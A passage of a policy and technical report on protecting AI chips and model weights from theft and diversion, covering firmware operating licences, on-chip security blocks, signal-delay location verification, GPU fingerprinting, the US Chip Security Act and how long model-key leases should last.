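Petrie's 2024 paper proposes an operating licence that a chipmaker could add to existing accelerators through a firmware update. Each licence is a small signed file with three fields: the number of clock cycles it allows, the ID of the chip it is for, and a licence ID. Petrie chose clock cycles because every AI chip can count them and they closely track the time a chip spends in use.

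At startup, the chip checks its permanent storage for a licence. It accepts one only if the chip identifier matches, the allowance of clock cycles is reasonable (not negative, for example), the regulator's signature is valid, and the licence ID is higher than any it has used before. It then records the ID as used, adds the allowance to its meter and starts computing. The meter counts down with each clock cycle. When it reaches zero, the chip halts and checks for another licence, and it stays halted if there isn't one.

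Petrie's example licence allows $10^{15}$ clock cycles. On a chip running at 1.7 GHz, that would last

$$\frac{10^{15}}{1.7 \times 10^{9}} \approx 588{,}000 \text{ seconds} \approx 6.8 \text{ days}$$

At full speed, the server that produces 5,000 tokens per second could produce about 2.9 billion before the licence runs out. Running the chip at half speed would make the licence last 13.6 days but would not give the holder any more cycles. If a model is spread across eight accelerators, it stops when the first accelerator's licence runs out, unless the software can run the model on the other seven.

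The chip has to keep a record of which licences it has used. Ordinary flash memory is unsuitable because the owner can usually write to it. Signing the record would stop the owner from forging one, but the owner could still put back an old, correctly signed record, which is the same rollback attack as before. Petrie therefore suggests fuses, like those that record the oldest firmware version a chip may run. A blown fuse can't be restored, so a count stored in fuses can only go up.

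A chip may have only tens or hundreds of spare fuse bits. If it had 64 and used one for each 6.8-day licence, it would run out after about 14 months. For the fuses to last five years, each licence would have to cover about 28 days. Restarts use up the fuses faster, because the meter loses its remaining allowance when the power goes off, and the chip then needs a new licence, and another fuse, each time it starts.

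The design lets a chip store several licences in advance so that it doesn't have to stop work whenever one runs out, but this also lets an owner stockpile them. A thief who takes a server with four unused licences for each chip can restart it and run it for another 27 days, even though restarting erases the rest of the current licence. Petrie proposes that the regulator require attested evidence that a chip has used its earlier licences before issuing more. This limits the stockpile to the number of licences the regulator allows to be outstanding at once.

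If a chip has no suitable permanent memory, Petrie proposes that it generate a request containing random data at every startup and wait for a signed reply. This use of the nonce protocol needs no record of old licences, and a saved reply won't work after the next restart. This version is better for a developer worried about theft, but Petrie presents it as a fallback because it makes the system more complex.

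Petrie infers from NVIDIA's product documentation that the H100 has the essential features: signed firmware, protection against reverting to older firmware, and secure permanent memory. Petrie couldn't tell how much of that memory is free. The paper estimates that a proof of concept would take three months and a more robust version six.

When the licence expires, the chip halts but doesn't erase the weights in its memory. A halted chip can't use them, so this makes little difference unless the holder later obtains another licence. The model key is a bigger problem because NVIDIA's architecture keeps it in the virtual machine, which an accelerator's operating licence doesn't affect. A holder with a sealed key might install other accelerators that still had licences, restart the server, and load the weights onto those. A key lease in the virtual machine would cover this case, and could be used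 together with the operating licence.

### Thousands of off-switches on one chip

Firmware runs on a small number of components, and a skilled attacker may need to defeat only one of them. Petrie's 2025 design instead spreads thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, across the chip. Each block does a simple task the chip needs, such as directing data left or right according to its address, and stops without a current licence. Even a few faulty parts would spoil the chip's results, so an attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits beside them.

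Every block generates its own nonce, checks its own licence and keeps its own allowance. The allowance starts at zero when the chip powers on, rises when a valid licence arrives and falls by one with each operation the block permits. Because the nonces are new each time, stockpiled licences are useless. If a thief has to unplug the server to move it, the chip loses any remaining allowance and won't compute until the authority issues a new set of licences. An honest operator also needs a new set after every power cut.

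Most of a block is the circuit that checks signatures. Petrie cites a compact one of about 9,000 logic gates, which at four transistors per gate is 36,000 transistors. The random number generator can need as few as 70 more, and Petrie rounds the total to 40,000. For 10,000 blocks on a chip with 80 billion transistors, the size of an H100, the share is

$$\frac{10{,}000 \times 40{,}000}{80 \times 10^{9}} = 0.5\%$$

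The blocks therefore take up little area, but Petrie acknowledges that fitting thousands of them around the chip's other circuits would complicate its layout, and that a faulty block could stop a legitimate user's chip from working.

A chip could include several types of block, so that one weakness wouldn't defeat them all. For example, designers who didn't trust the random number generator could make each nonce from the block's identifier and a permanent counter. With a new licence each day for five years, each block of this type would need about 2,000 antifuse bits (an antifuse is a link that conducts permanently once programmed). Designers can give a new chip all the space its licence counter needs, whereas a firmware update can use only the fuses the manufacturer left unused.

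The blocks, like the 2024 firmware, stop the computation without erasing the weights. The table compares these two designs against a key lease in the virtual machine, on the assumption that the firmware uses stored licences.

| | Software in the virtual machine | Chip firmware | Dedicated circuits |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it counts | Time, tokens or both | Clock cycles | Operations in each block |
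| If the holder pauses the machine | Time keeps running; the token count stops with the work | The count stops with the work | The count stops with the work |
| If the holder restarts it | Key and lease both disappear, unless the software saved them | The current allowance disappears, but the chip can use a saved licence | The allowance returns to zero, and saved licences don't work |
| Weights at expiry | The software can overwrite them | Remain in memory while the power is on, but the chip can't use them | Remain in memory while the power is on, but the chip can't use them |
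| What it needs | A new software image | New firmware | New chips |

### What engineers have built so far

Petrie's papers present designs, with no working chip or test results. Ansari's April 2026 review rates both on-chip metering and embedded off-switches as "requires R&D", a category for mechanisms that are plausible but lack working prototypes. It cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop them, and that it would take another four years for enough of the new chips to be in use.

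Ansari also compares the security blocks with two alternatives. The first is a separate processor in a tamper-proof enclosure that controls everything going in and out of the AI chip. It is easier to protect physically, but an attacker has only one thing to defeat, and nobody has published how much it would reduce performance. The second is to adapt the H100's existing performance counters. This would be the cheapest option, but Ansari considers it the weakest against an adversary because the counters are accessible through firmware and were designed for debugging.

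Some of the parts already exist. O'Gara and colleagues point to Intel On Demand, a commercial product in which customers buy licences to unlock features of a processor. This shows that a chipmaker can sell hardware whose functions depend on a signed licence, though Intel's customers have much less reason to attack it than a thief would. A forum post, *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?*, mentions that an early prototype of the enclosed-processor design was demonstrated in November 2024. Forzani's Princeton thesis, *Hardware-Enforced AI Kill-Switch via Trusted Monitor* (2026), implements a stop circuit in the design code of two GPUs, but the circuit waits for an outside signal, which a holder can block by isolating the chip.

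*WADJET* (El-Hadedy, 2026) describes the closest thing to a tested operating licence, a gate built on an FPGA, which is a chip whose circuits can be configured after manufacture. A separate authority encrypts each job for the accelerator together with a sequence number. The gate checks the whole job, accepts it only if its number is higher than any before, marks the approval as used, and then starts the accelerator. In a test with a small language model, the gate released all 21,000 approved jobs and none of the 14,700 that El-Hadedy had altered or repeated. It added about ten microseconds to each job, or about two milliseconds to each pass through the model, which takes 210 jobs.

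An accelerator behind this gate stops when it runs out of approved jobs, as it should under an operating licence. But El-Hadedy wanted to control faulty or hostile software and did not try to stop a thief. A job specifies where the accelerator should find its data but not what the data is, so a holder with a stockpile of approved jobs could presumably use them for new prompts. A reset also clears the gate's key and its memory of past jobs. El-Hadedy therefore assumes that untrusted software can't trigger a reset and load a different key, and excludes physical attacks. An isolated holder can restart the accelerator, so a version for stolen accelerators would have to prevent the holder from loading a new key afterward.

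### Renewal at a site with no connection

Some customers keep their servers on an air-gapped network, which has no link to the outside. Designers call their schemes "offline licensing" partly because the schemes can work at such sites. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes licences that arrive digitally or on physical media, with people carrying out the check-in if the chip has no connection.

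In Petrie's firmware design, the operator sends its chips' identifiers to the regulator by email or through a web portal, using a computer outside the secure network. The regulator signs the licences, and the operator carries them into the network on a storage device. Nothing has to leave the network at each renewal, because the operator already knows the identifiers. The regulator can issue several licences at once to save trips, but anyone who seizes the site can use the stockpiled licences.

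If each chip generates a nonce, someone has to carry the nonces out as well as the licences in. Petrie's 2025 paper puts the outgoing data at about 10 kilobytes, presumably for each chip. A secure site may object even to this tiny amount, because nonces and encrypted secrets both look like random data. A compromised chip could hide 256-bit keys among its nonces, and about 300 such keys fit in 10 kilobytes. The site would also need an extra trip after every power cut.

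An offline licence can therefore arrive by courier on a storage device instead of over a network, but the authority must still agree to issue it. Someone who has stolen the servers and cut off all contact gets no more licences by either route.

A thief may instead stay in contact with the authority through an accomplice. Suppose a customer secretly sells 8 of its 100 servers. The buyer can send the nonces from those 8 to the customer, who submits them with those from the other 92 and passes the licences back to the buyer. The signatures and nonces will all be correct, so the authority would need another way to detect that the servers had moved, such as the unannounced inspections that Petrie recommends in the 2024 paper.

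### Ways to defeat an expiring permission

Expiry works only if the meter counts correctly. An attacker with the right equipment might interfere with the wires that feed the meter, or briefly change the voltage to make the chip skip a check. Petrie's firmware design could compare several meters and discard the remaining allowance if they disagree. Petrie is mainly concerned with attacks on thousands of chips, which the security blocks make harder. A developer has more to fear from a careful attack on a single server, because one server may be enough to run the model.

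The approved software or firmware may also contain a flaw that lets the holder avoid the check. Manufacturers normally respond by releasing a corrected version and raising the minimum version that the chip will accept. An isolated device receives neither change, so the holder can use a flaw that someone finds two years after the theft. Such a flaw in the firmware would let a halted chip start again, but a flaw in a key lease is less useful after the lease expires, provided the software really did erase the key and the weights. Erasure therefore gives some protection against flaws that nobody has discovered yet.

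Finally, anyone who steals the authority's signing key can issue unlimited permissions. Petrie suggests requiring several signatures, for example from two-thirds of the approved regulators, and using different keys for different batches of chips. In the security blocks, the public keys that check the signatures are part of the circuit, which prevents tampering but also makes it impossible to replace them after a theft. If the authority loses its own signing keys, every chip that depends on them will stop permanently when its allowance runs out. Petrie recommends keeping encrypted backups in several places, though each backup then needs guarding as carefully as the original.

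## Checking a chip's location by signal delay

A customer who secretly sells 8 of its 100 servers may keep receiving renewals for them, because a correct signature doesn't show where a chip is. Timing the chip's reply shows roughly where it is. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within a few thousandths of a second can't be on another continent.

*Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 report by Brass and Aarne for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), worked out how to use signal delay to locate AI chips, and later proposals build on it. The report compares signal delay with two more familiar methods. GPS is accurate to within 3 to 100 metres, but the device reports its own position, and about $200 of equipment can feed it false satellite signals. The real signals also may not reach a chip inside a data centre. Using signals from nearby phone masts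 or wifi routers is accurate to within 50 to 500 metres in good conditions, but it relies on insecure protocols and would usually require an added antenna.

Signal delay is much less precise, with an error of 10 to 1,000 kilometres. Brass and Aarne still prefer it because it is harder to falsify and probably needs no new hardware. Falsification is a concern because whoever holds a smuggled or stolen chip has a good reason to lie about where it is.

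### From a delay to a distance

A landmark server, which is a trusted server at a known place, does the timing. One check goes roughly like this:

1. The landmark generates a nonce, notes the time and sends the nonce to the chip.
2. The chip signs the nonce with its private key and sends the signature back.
3. The landmark notes when the signature arrives and checks it against the chip's public key.
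4. From the time taken, the landmark calculates the greatest distance at which the chip could be.

Either the landmark or the chip can start the exchange. If the landmark starts it, only the landmark's clock matters, so the holder gains nothing by tampering with the chip's clock.

Let $t$ be the time between sending the nonce and receiving the signature, $p$ the time the chip takes to sign, and $v$ the speed of the signal. The distance $d$ to the chip then satisfies

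$$d \le \frac{v\,(t - p)}{2}$$

with the division by two because the signal has to go there and back. Light covers about 300,000 km a second in a vacuum. If the signing time is negligible, a reply after 10 milliseconds (ms) puts the chip at most 1,500 km away. Light in optical fibre travels at about two-thirds of that speed, which reduces the limit to about 1,000 km.

| Round-trip time | Limit at light speed in a vacuum | Limit in fibre |
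|---|---|---|
| 1 ms | 150 km | 100 km |
| 10 ms | 1,500 km | 1,000 km |
| 50 ms | 7,500 km | 5,000 km |
| 200 ms | 30,000 km | 20,000 km |

A reply that takes 200 ms doesn't rule out any location on Earth, since no two places are more than about 20,000 km apart. The vacuum figures are safer to use, because whoever holds the chip could send the signal part of the way by radio, which is faster than fibre.

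Signing time needs similar caution, so the landmark should subtract only the shortest time in which anyone could produce the signature. If it allows 5 ms and the holder can get the chip to sign in 1 ms, the remaining 4 ms is enough to hide another 600 km at light speed.

One landmark may be enough to show that a chip is not in a particular country. The Chinese island of Hainan is roughly 2,000 km from Singapore, so a signal needs at least 13 ms for the round trip. If a chip responds to a landmark in Singapore within 5 ms, it isn't in Hainan. IAPS treats this narrower problem separately from finding a chip that could be anywhere, and thinks a solution is probably worth adding to chips as soon as possible. It estimates that a software-only system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years.

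### Narrowing the area with several landmarks

The reply delay to each landmark sets the radius of a circle around it, and the chip must be inside all the circles. Suppose landmarks A and B are 1,200 km apart, and the chip answers A in 7 ms and B in 8 ms. At fibre speed, the chip is within 700 km of A and 800 km of B. The circles overlap in a lens about 300 km wide and 900 km long, roughly an eighth the area of the smaller circle. Another landmark off to one side would shrink the lens further.

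Real networks are slower than this. Cables take detours and packets wait in queues at routers, and each extra millisecond adds 100 km to the radius at fibre speed. If congestion makes the reply to B take 11 ms instead of 8, the radius of the circle around B grows to 1,100 km and the lens becomes twice as wide.

Since congestion never makes a signal arrive early, a landmark can repeat the check many times and use only the fastest reply. If each attempt had an independent 5 per cent chance of avoiding congestion, at least one of 100 attempts would avoid it 99.4 per cent of the time. But repeating the check doesn't remove the delay caused by a cable's route, so a useful system needs landmarks fairly close to the chips. IAPS acknowledges that choosing their locations is not trivial.

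Correcting for the usual network delays can make a chip seem closer than it is. If signals on some route normally take twice as long as the fibre calculation predicts, the operator of the landmarks might take a 10 ms reply to mean a distance of about 500 km. But IAPS warns that an adversary could avoid most of the congestion and detours by using dark fibre, which is spare cable outside the ordinary network. A chip 1,000 km away could then reply in 10 ms too. The physical limit of 1,000 km would still be correct.

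### Why a relay can't shorten the delay

The customer who sold 8 servers could leave a small computer at the original site to receive the challenges meant for the missing chips. This computer would have to forward each nonce to the buyer and wait for the reply, because the signing keys are inside the chips. It couldn't collect signatures in advance, because every nonce is new.

If $L$, $R$ and $C$ are the positions of the landmark, the relay and the chip, then

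$$|LR| + |RC| \ge |LC|$$

so a signal that goes through the relay travels at least as far as one that goes directly to the chip. With the buyer 2,000 km away, the detour adds at least 13 ms. The landmark would notice this easily if the servers used to answer in 2 ms.

The holder can delay the chip's replies by any amount, to all landmarks or only some. This makes the circles larger, but the chip's true position stays inside all of them. The holder can leave the verifier unsure where the chip is, but can't create false proof that it is near a landmark. This holds only if the verifier treats each delay as an upper limit on distance. If the verifier uses the delays to estimate the most likely position, the holder can shift that estimate in a chosen direction by slowing the replies to selected landmarks.

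A holder who adds delay also attracts attention, because the delay enlarges the area where the chip could be. According to the Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, an area that is too large, or that reaches into an adversary's territory, would itself indicate suspicious behaviour.

### If the signing key leaves the chip

The landmark measures the distance to whatever device holds the signing key. Someone who copies the key out of the chip can put it in a decoy computer at the original site. The decoy will sign every challenge on time while the chip runs somewhere else.

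In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel (2026) warn that an attacker with physical access might be able to extract the keys with a focused ion beam or a laser scanning microscope. They propose identifying each chip by small manufacturing differences in its hardware.

Their program makes the processing units on a GPU race to increase a shared counter. The order in which the units reach the counter varies between GPUs, and the values they read form a fingerprint. The server supplies a seed, a number that changes which parts of each unit participate and how long they wait, so the same GPU gives a different fingerprint for each seed. The manufacturer would record fingerprints for many seeds before selling the chip. A landmark could later send an unused seed and check both the fingerprint and how long the chip took to return it.

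Tee and Happel tested 24 H200 GPUs rented through a cloud provider. They ran each GPU 10 times with each of 2 seeds, for a total of 480 runs. For each GPU and seed, they recorded fingerprints from 8 runs and used the other 2 runs as checks. The closest recorded fingerprint belonged to the right GPU 98.8 per cent of the time. When they made two runs and used the better match, they identified the right GPU every time, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 98.5 to 100 per cent. A separate test with 8 GPUs and 16 seeds confirmed that different seeds produce clearly different fingerprints.

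These are good results for a proof of concept, but 24 chips is a small sample. At 98.8 per cent accuracy, one round of checks on 100,000 chips would misidentify about 1,200 of them. Accuracy might well fall in a larger fleet, which would contain more chips with similar fingerprints. Tee and Happel say that researchers still need to find out whether the fingerprints survive temperature changes, power cuts and transport, all of which a stolen chip is likely to go through.

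*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* reports that a different kind of fingerprint hardly changed while two Blackwell chips ran at full load. But the chips were different models, an RTX 5090 and an RTX PRO 6000, so the experiment could not show whether the method distinguishes two chips of the same model.

The running time may be a bigger problem. Each run of Tee and Happel's program takes about 2.9 seconds, which the landmark has to subtract from the total delay. A holder who made the program finish 1 per cent sooner would gain 29 ms, enough to hide about 2,900 km of fibre. Tee and Happel recognise that an adversary might speed up the run by overclocking the chip or optimising the program. Fingerprinting would need a much shorter or more predictable run before it could replace signatures in a timed check.

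Recording the fingerprints for each seed takes about 23 seconds with 8 runs per seed. Enough seeds for one check a day over five years would take nearly 12 hours per chip.

### A chip that doesn't answer

A holder who keeps the chip offline does not need a relay or a decoy. With the network cable unplugged, the nonce never reaches the chip, so there is no reply to time. The developer knows only where the chip was at the last successful check.

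IAPS lists chips that have stopped reporting among those regulators should treat as suspicious, but silence alone is weak evidence of theft. Suppose that in one month 1 per cent of a fleet of 10,000 accelerators go quiet for a day because of faults, maintenance or network trouble, and thieves take another 5. The developer has about 105 silent chips to investigate, and fewer than 1 in 20 of them are stolen. The stolen chips will stay silent for longer than most of the others, but waiting to see which ones do gives the thieves more time to use the model.

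Meanwhile, the model keeps running. IAPS compares location checks with registers of stolen mobile phones, which let a network refuse to connect a listed phone, though the phone still runs whatever is stored on it. IAPS also mentions region locking, which would disable a chip or limit some of its functions if nobody could verify its location, but leaves the details of building it to other work.

A developer could get a similar effect with a key lease, by renewing it only if the device gives a valid signature and its fastest reply arrives within a set time:

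$$\text{renew} = \text{valid signature} \;\land\; t_{\min} < t_{\max}$$

An isolated holder's lease would run out with or without the location check, which makes a difference only if the device stays online.

| What happens to the device | Ordinary key lease | Lease that also requires a passed location check |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone isolates it, wherever it is | Model stops when the lease runs out | Same |
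| A thief moves it far away and keeps it online | Renewals continue until somebody reports the theft | Renewals stop |
| A thief moves it a few kilometres and keeps it online | Renewals continue until somebody reports the theft | Renewals probably continue |
| Someone seizes it in place and keeps it online | Renewals continue until somebody reports the seizure | Same |

### Finding a device that stays online

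Location checks are most useful against an operator who quietly sells equipment and keeps renewing its leases, because the developer has no other automatic sign that anything has changed.

A developer could probably add a location check without waiting for NVIDIA. The approved software in the confidential virtual machine already has a private key that never leaves protected memory, and it could use this key to answer landmarks that the developer runs. This would locate the server rather than the individual accelerator, but the server's location is arguably more important to a developer whose model key is in the virtual machine.

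A signal-delay check is less likely to detect a short move than a long one. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) that the method is accurate to about 20 miles (32 km) at best. A signal in fibre covers that distance and back in about a third of a millisecond. A stolen server plugged in across town will probably pass the check.

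The developer may still notice a short move by comparing a server's delay with its past delays. If a server has answered in 1.2 ms for a year and suddenly takes 1.9 ms, it may have moved, even though both delays are acceptable. IAPS cautions that a change in the data centre's connection can have the same effect, so the increase is a reason to investigate rather than to cut the server off.

Even a perfectly accurate location check would not help when someone takes over the building, because every server is still where it should be and passes. The servers would also pass if a customer kept using the model after its contract ended.

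An air-gapped site can't use this check. Its staff can carry nonces and signatures in and out on a storage device, but a round trip of an hour shows only that the chip is within 540 million km. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that supports legislation on chip location, suggests on-site audits for offline data centres.

### CSET's comparison with inspections

CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* (September 2026), by Feldgoise, Miller and Dohmen, compares five categories of methods for locating exported chips: physical inspections, mail-in inspections, video inspections, inventory management tools, and geolocation, which includes GPS, network-based methods and signal delay. It judges them by verifiability, accuracy, security and repeatability. Only physical inspections and signal delay meet all four criteria. Feldgoise told Tavenner that the others fall short on security, and some also on verifiability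 or accuracy.

Feldgoise and colleagues compared the costs of the two remaining methods by simulating more than 10 million scenarios and estimating how many diverted chips each method would find. Physical inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar than signal-delay checks in any scenario. According to CSET's *Export Controls* page, they concluded that the most effective approach would probably combine signal-delay checks with a small number of inspections.

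That comparison is about enforcing export controls across a very large number of chips, but a developer with a few hundred provisioned accelerators in three buildings might be able to afford to send an inspector. An inspector can also discover that a server that has stopped responding is still in its rack with a broken network card, or that the building is under new management, neither of which a landmark can detect.

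CSET expects location checks to give investigators leads and make smuggling more expensive, but not to prevent it. It warns that the checks have significant shortcomings that have received too little attention. Feldgoise told Tavenner that nobody can know exactly how much smuggling the extra cost would deter. Avellar notes in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* that signal-delay checks show little while chips are being shipped or are waiting in a warehouse. The checks also can't locate a stolen server while it is switched off.

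The CSET report also recommends that a single body know where each chip is supposed to be, even after several changes of owner. To avoid conflicts of interest, an independent company certified by the American export-control agency would run the landmark servers. A developer checking its own fleet needs a similar record of where each chip should be. Otherwise, a customer could sell a server abroad and explain its new location as an office move.

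### NVIDIA's location software

NVIDIA announced a tool called Fleet Intelligence in December 2025. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an MIT Technology Review article, reports that it lets customers monitor their chips' performance across data centres and could also indicate which country the chips are in. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the tool now covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs and uses server telemetry and communication delays to assess their location.

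NVIDIA said on 30 November 2026 that it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use the tool, which has been optional until now (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). Neoclouds are newer cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips. NVIDIA has not said when the requirement will start, according to Voltgrid News.

Such a requirement may discourage a neocloud from selling its GPUs, since it would have to explain to NVIDIA why they had stopped reporting. It does much less against a thief who never agreed to NVIDIA's terms. NVIDIA presents the software as a monitoring tool, so a GPU that stops reporting would presumably keep running whatever model it had loaded.

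### The US Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would require some form of location check for advanced chips that leave the United States. The original bill, from May 2025, required location verification within 180 days, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. The version the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 allows up to a year.

In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) quotes the main provisions of the bill's March version. The Commerce Department would have to require a "chip security mechanism" for reliably verifying whether someone has illegally diverted a chip to a destination of concern. The mechanism could be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure. Commerce would choose among several options, including signal-delay checks and periodic audits at the buyer's site. Rehman, who has no legal training, objects that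 "periodic" audits need not be unannounced, so an operator could move incriminating equipment before the auditors arrive.

*US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) describes the bill as requiring either location tracking or inventory monitoring, so it might become law without leading to any signal-delay checks. Commerce might accept inventory monitoring, which CSET rejected as not secure enough and which a determined smuggler could defeat. The requirement also applies only to chips that go abroad, so it would not cover a server that is stolen and kept in the United States.

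The provisions Rehman quotes are about detecting diversion and do not require a way to disable a chip. The Center for AI Safety quotes a clause, apparently from an earlier version, that would bar the government from requiring chipmakers to include kill switches or geofencing (limits on where a chip will work). That clause would not by itself stop a developer from refusing to renew its own key leases.

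The bill would become law through the annual defence bill. By July 2026, lawmakers were trying to add three export-control measures to the defence bill (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). The full House had passed its version by mid-October (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*). On 3 December, Senate Banking chair Tim Scott backed the chip measures for the first time (Political Wire, 2026, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*).

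Faisal reports that Scott's approval was the last one the sponsors needed, and that the final text could appear within days. As of 4 December, Congress still had to pass the combined bill. The final text will also determine whether the clause on kill switches is kept.

### Objections from industry

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, says NVIDIA's representatives told him in technical discussions, "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The representatives put nothing in writing, and NVIDIA did not respond to requests to confirm the remark.

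NVIDIA's own software is better evidence than a private conversation. If a tool already uses communication delays to assess the location of 100,000 GPUs, the basic method is almost certainly feasible, although this doesn't show that it would withstand a skilled adversary. AI Frontiers' *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* similarly argues that a firmware update would be enough to add the checks and that they would be useful even if they were not fully secure.

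Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports that the association and another trade group, TechNet, have also asked Congress for a review of feasibility and standards before it legislates. CSET's recommendation partly meets this request. Regulators would at first let each company choose its own method, and would require a particular one, if at all, only after a testing period.

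Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that tracking isn't feasible at scale, and that a location means little without context. A GPU in Singapore might be serving an American company's customers or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China. The objection about scale looks weaker now than it did in May 2025, but the one about context still holds. It applies equally to a stolen model, since an unauthorized person can control a server that is still in its approved building.

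Critics also object that the checks could make chips less secure. R Street Institute's *The Export Control Cascade Part 2* (2026) argues that the bill would give attackers something new to exploit. According to Transformer, NVIDIA worries that overseas customers will trust its chips less if they suspect a backdoor. Supporters such as the Center for AI Safety reply that companies would keep the location data to themselves unless they found credible evidence of diversion or tampering, and that operators already monitor each GPU's temperature and power use.

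The security objection is stronger if a failed check can stop the model. Anyone who can slow an honest customer's network connection can make the customer's servers look far away, and if lease renewal depends on the location check, a few milliseconds of extra delay could take the model offline. A developer who ties renewal to the check has to decide how many failures to tolerate before letting a lease expire.

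## Deciding how long a chip may run without renewal, and who renews it

A device that has lost contact with its developer has no way to distinguish theft from a network outage. Its software has to treat both cases alike, so however long a lease lets an honest customer work through an outage, anyone who deliberately keeps the device offline can use it for just as long. The length of the lease is therefore the main design choice.

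### Residual use and outages

Suppose each renewal resets the remaining time to $L$, the length of the lease, instead of adding to what is left. A holder who can choose when to disconnect the device will do it just after a renewal and get almost all of $L$. If devices renew only when their leases run out, and the theft happens at a random time, the holder gets $L/2$ on average. A stockpile of $n$ unused renewals gives the holder another $nL$.

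Waiting until the last minute is hard on honest customers, because even a brief outage at the wrong time stops the model. If the device renews at regular intervals of $R$ instead, its remaining time is always between $L - R$ and $L$, so

$$\text{outage it can always survive} = L - R, \qquad \text{average residual use} = L - \frac{R}{2}$$

Renewing halfway through each lease lets the customer keep running through any outage shorter than $L/2$. It also raises the average time a thief can use a stolen chip from $L/2$ to $3L/4$, because the lease always has at least $L/2$ left when the chip is stolen.

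The table applies this to the loss of 1,000 chips that renew halfway. Each eight-chip server is assumed to produce 5,000 tokens per second, so the 125 servers together produce 625,000.

| Lease | Residual use, at most | Residual use, on average | Tokens, at most | Outage a customer can always survive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One hour | 1,000 chip-hours | 750 chip-hours | 2.25 billion | 30 minutes |
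| One day | 24,000 chip-hours | 18,000 chip-hours | 54 billion | 12 hours |
| One week | 168,000 chip-hours | 126,000 chip-hours | 378 billion | 3.5 days |

If a working AI agent generates about 50 tokens per second, the 1,000 chips could run 12,500 agents at once. A one-day lease would give the holder up to 300,000 hours of agent work, or about 150 years at 2,000 working hours a year. A single stolen server would give up to 2,400 hours, or about 1.2 years.

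Renewing halfway through a lease is simple, but it makes the lease longer than necessary. A customer who needs to survive a 12-hour outage could renew a 24-hour lease every 12 hours or a 13-hour lease every hour. Both protect the customer equally well, but the shorter lease cuts the worst-case residual use from 24 hours to 13. The extra messages add little load, since 1,000 chips that each renew hourly send an average of one request every 3.6 seconds. However often the chips renew, the worst-case residual use can't be shorter than the outage they can survive.

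How long an outage to allow for depends on the site. Imagine a connection that fails 12 times a year for an average of two hours, with durations that follow an exponential distribution. The expected number of failures per year that last longer than $T$ hours is

$$12\,e^{-T/2}$$

The model could stop about nine times a year with a tolerance of 30 minutes, but only about once in 34 years with a tolerance of 12 hours. A week-long lease would therefore gain the customer almost nothing. Real connections probably have more very long outages than this formula predicts, because flood damage and broken undersea cables can take days to repair. A developer should use the site's own records if it can get them, and should also count failures of the renewal service, which affect every customer at once.

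The developer can make an unexpected lapse less disruptive by having the software stop the model first and erase it later. A server could stop answering prompts when its lease expired, wait six hours for a late renewal, and then overwrite the weights and the key. An honest site that reconnected within those six hours would avoid a new key release and a slow reload. Someone who kept a stolen or diverted server offline would get no more output, but would have six more hours to attack a chip with readable weights in its memory. That risk is probably acceptable in a guarded building, but less so where the developer expects a well-equipped thief.

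### Leases for three kinds of site

In its own data centre, a developer can use a lease of one hour and renew it every five minutes. It can keep the model key only in memory, since a restarted server can quickly get the key again. The key broker and the renewal service should be in another building, or someone who seizes the data centre could keep renewing the leases. With an even shorter lease, a fault in the renewal service would halt the developer's whole business within minutes. This arrangement gives little protection against employees who can change the approved software or approve renewals themselves.

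A foreign cloud site needs more allowance for outages, so the 13-hour lease with hourly renewals would suit it better. The key would again exist only in memory, and the broker would be outside the country. The developer also has to worry about an operator who quietly sells servers and keeps them online, which an expiring lease doesn't prevent. Tying renewal to signal delay guards against a sale to a distant buyer, and a list of permitted processors stops someone from getting a key by putting a stolen card into an unknown server. But if the host country's government takes over the building and leaves the network connected, every automatic check still passes, so the developer has to hear about the takeover and refuse the next renewal.

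An air-gapped customer is the hardest case, because someone has to carry in each renewal and the customer wants its servers to restart without outside help. The developer could seal the key to each server's TPM and issue a four-week lease. After a restart, the software can't determine how long the server was off, so the lease also needs a token limit, with the count protected by a permanent counter in the TPM. A token limit can restrict use much more tightly than a time limit. Suppose one server normally produces 60 million tokens a day but could produce 432 million. At full capacity, it would produce about 12 billion in four weeks. A limit of twice the customer's normal use would cap this at about 3.4 billion, 72 per cent less, without shortening the lease.

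The table assumes that the holder isolates the equipment at once, that the hardware's protections work, and that nobody has stockpiled renewals.

| What the holder takes | Developer's own data centre | Foreign cloud site | Air-gapped customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerator alone, powered off | Nothing, because the card has no model key | Nothing, for the same reason | Nothing, because the sealed key opens only in its own server |
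| Whole server, restarted | Nothing, because the key was only in memory | Nothing, for the same reason | Any tokens left in the lease |
| Whole server, kept powered | Up to 1 hour | Up to 13 hours | Any tokens left, for up to 4 weeks |
| Data centre seized in place | Up to 1 hour | Up to 13 hours | Any tokens left, and restarts may extend the 4 weeks |

Some air-gapped customers will want a key broker on site so that they can replace broken servers. That broker needs a lease too. If its own permission lasts for $L_b$ and it can grant leases of length $L_m$ until the last minute, someone who seizes the site can run the model for

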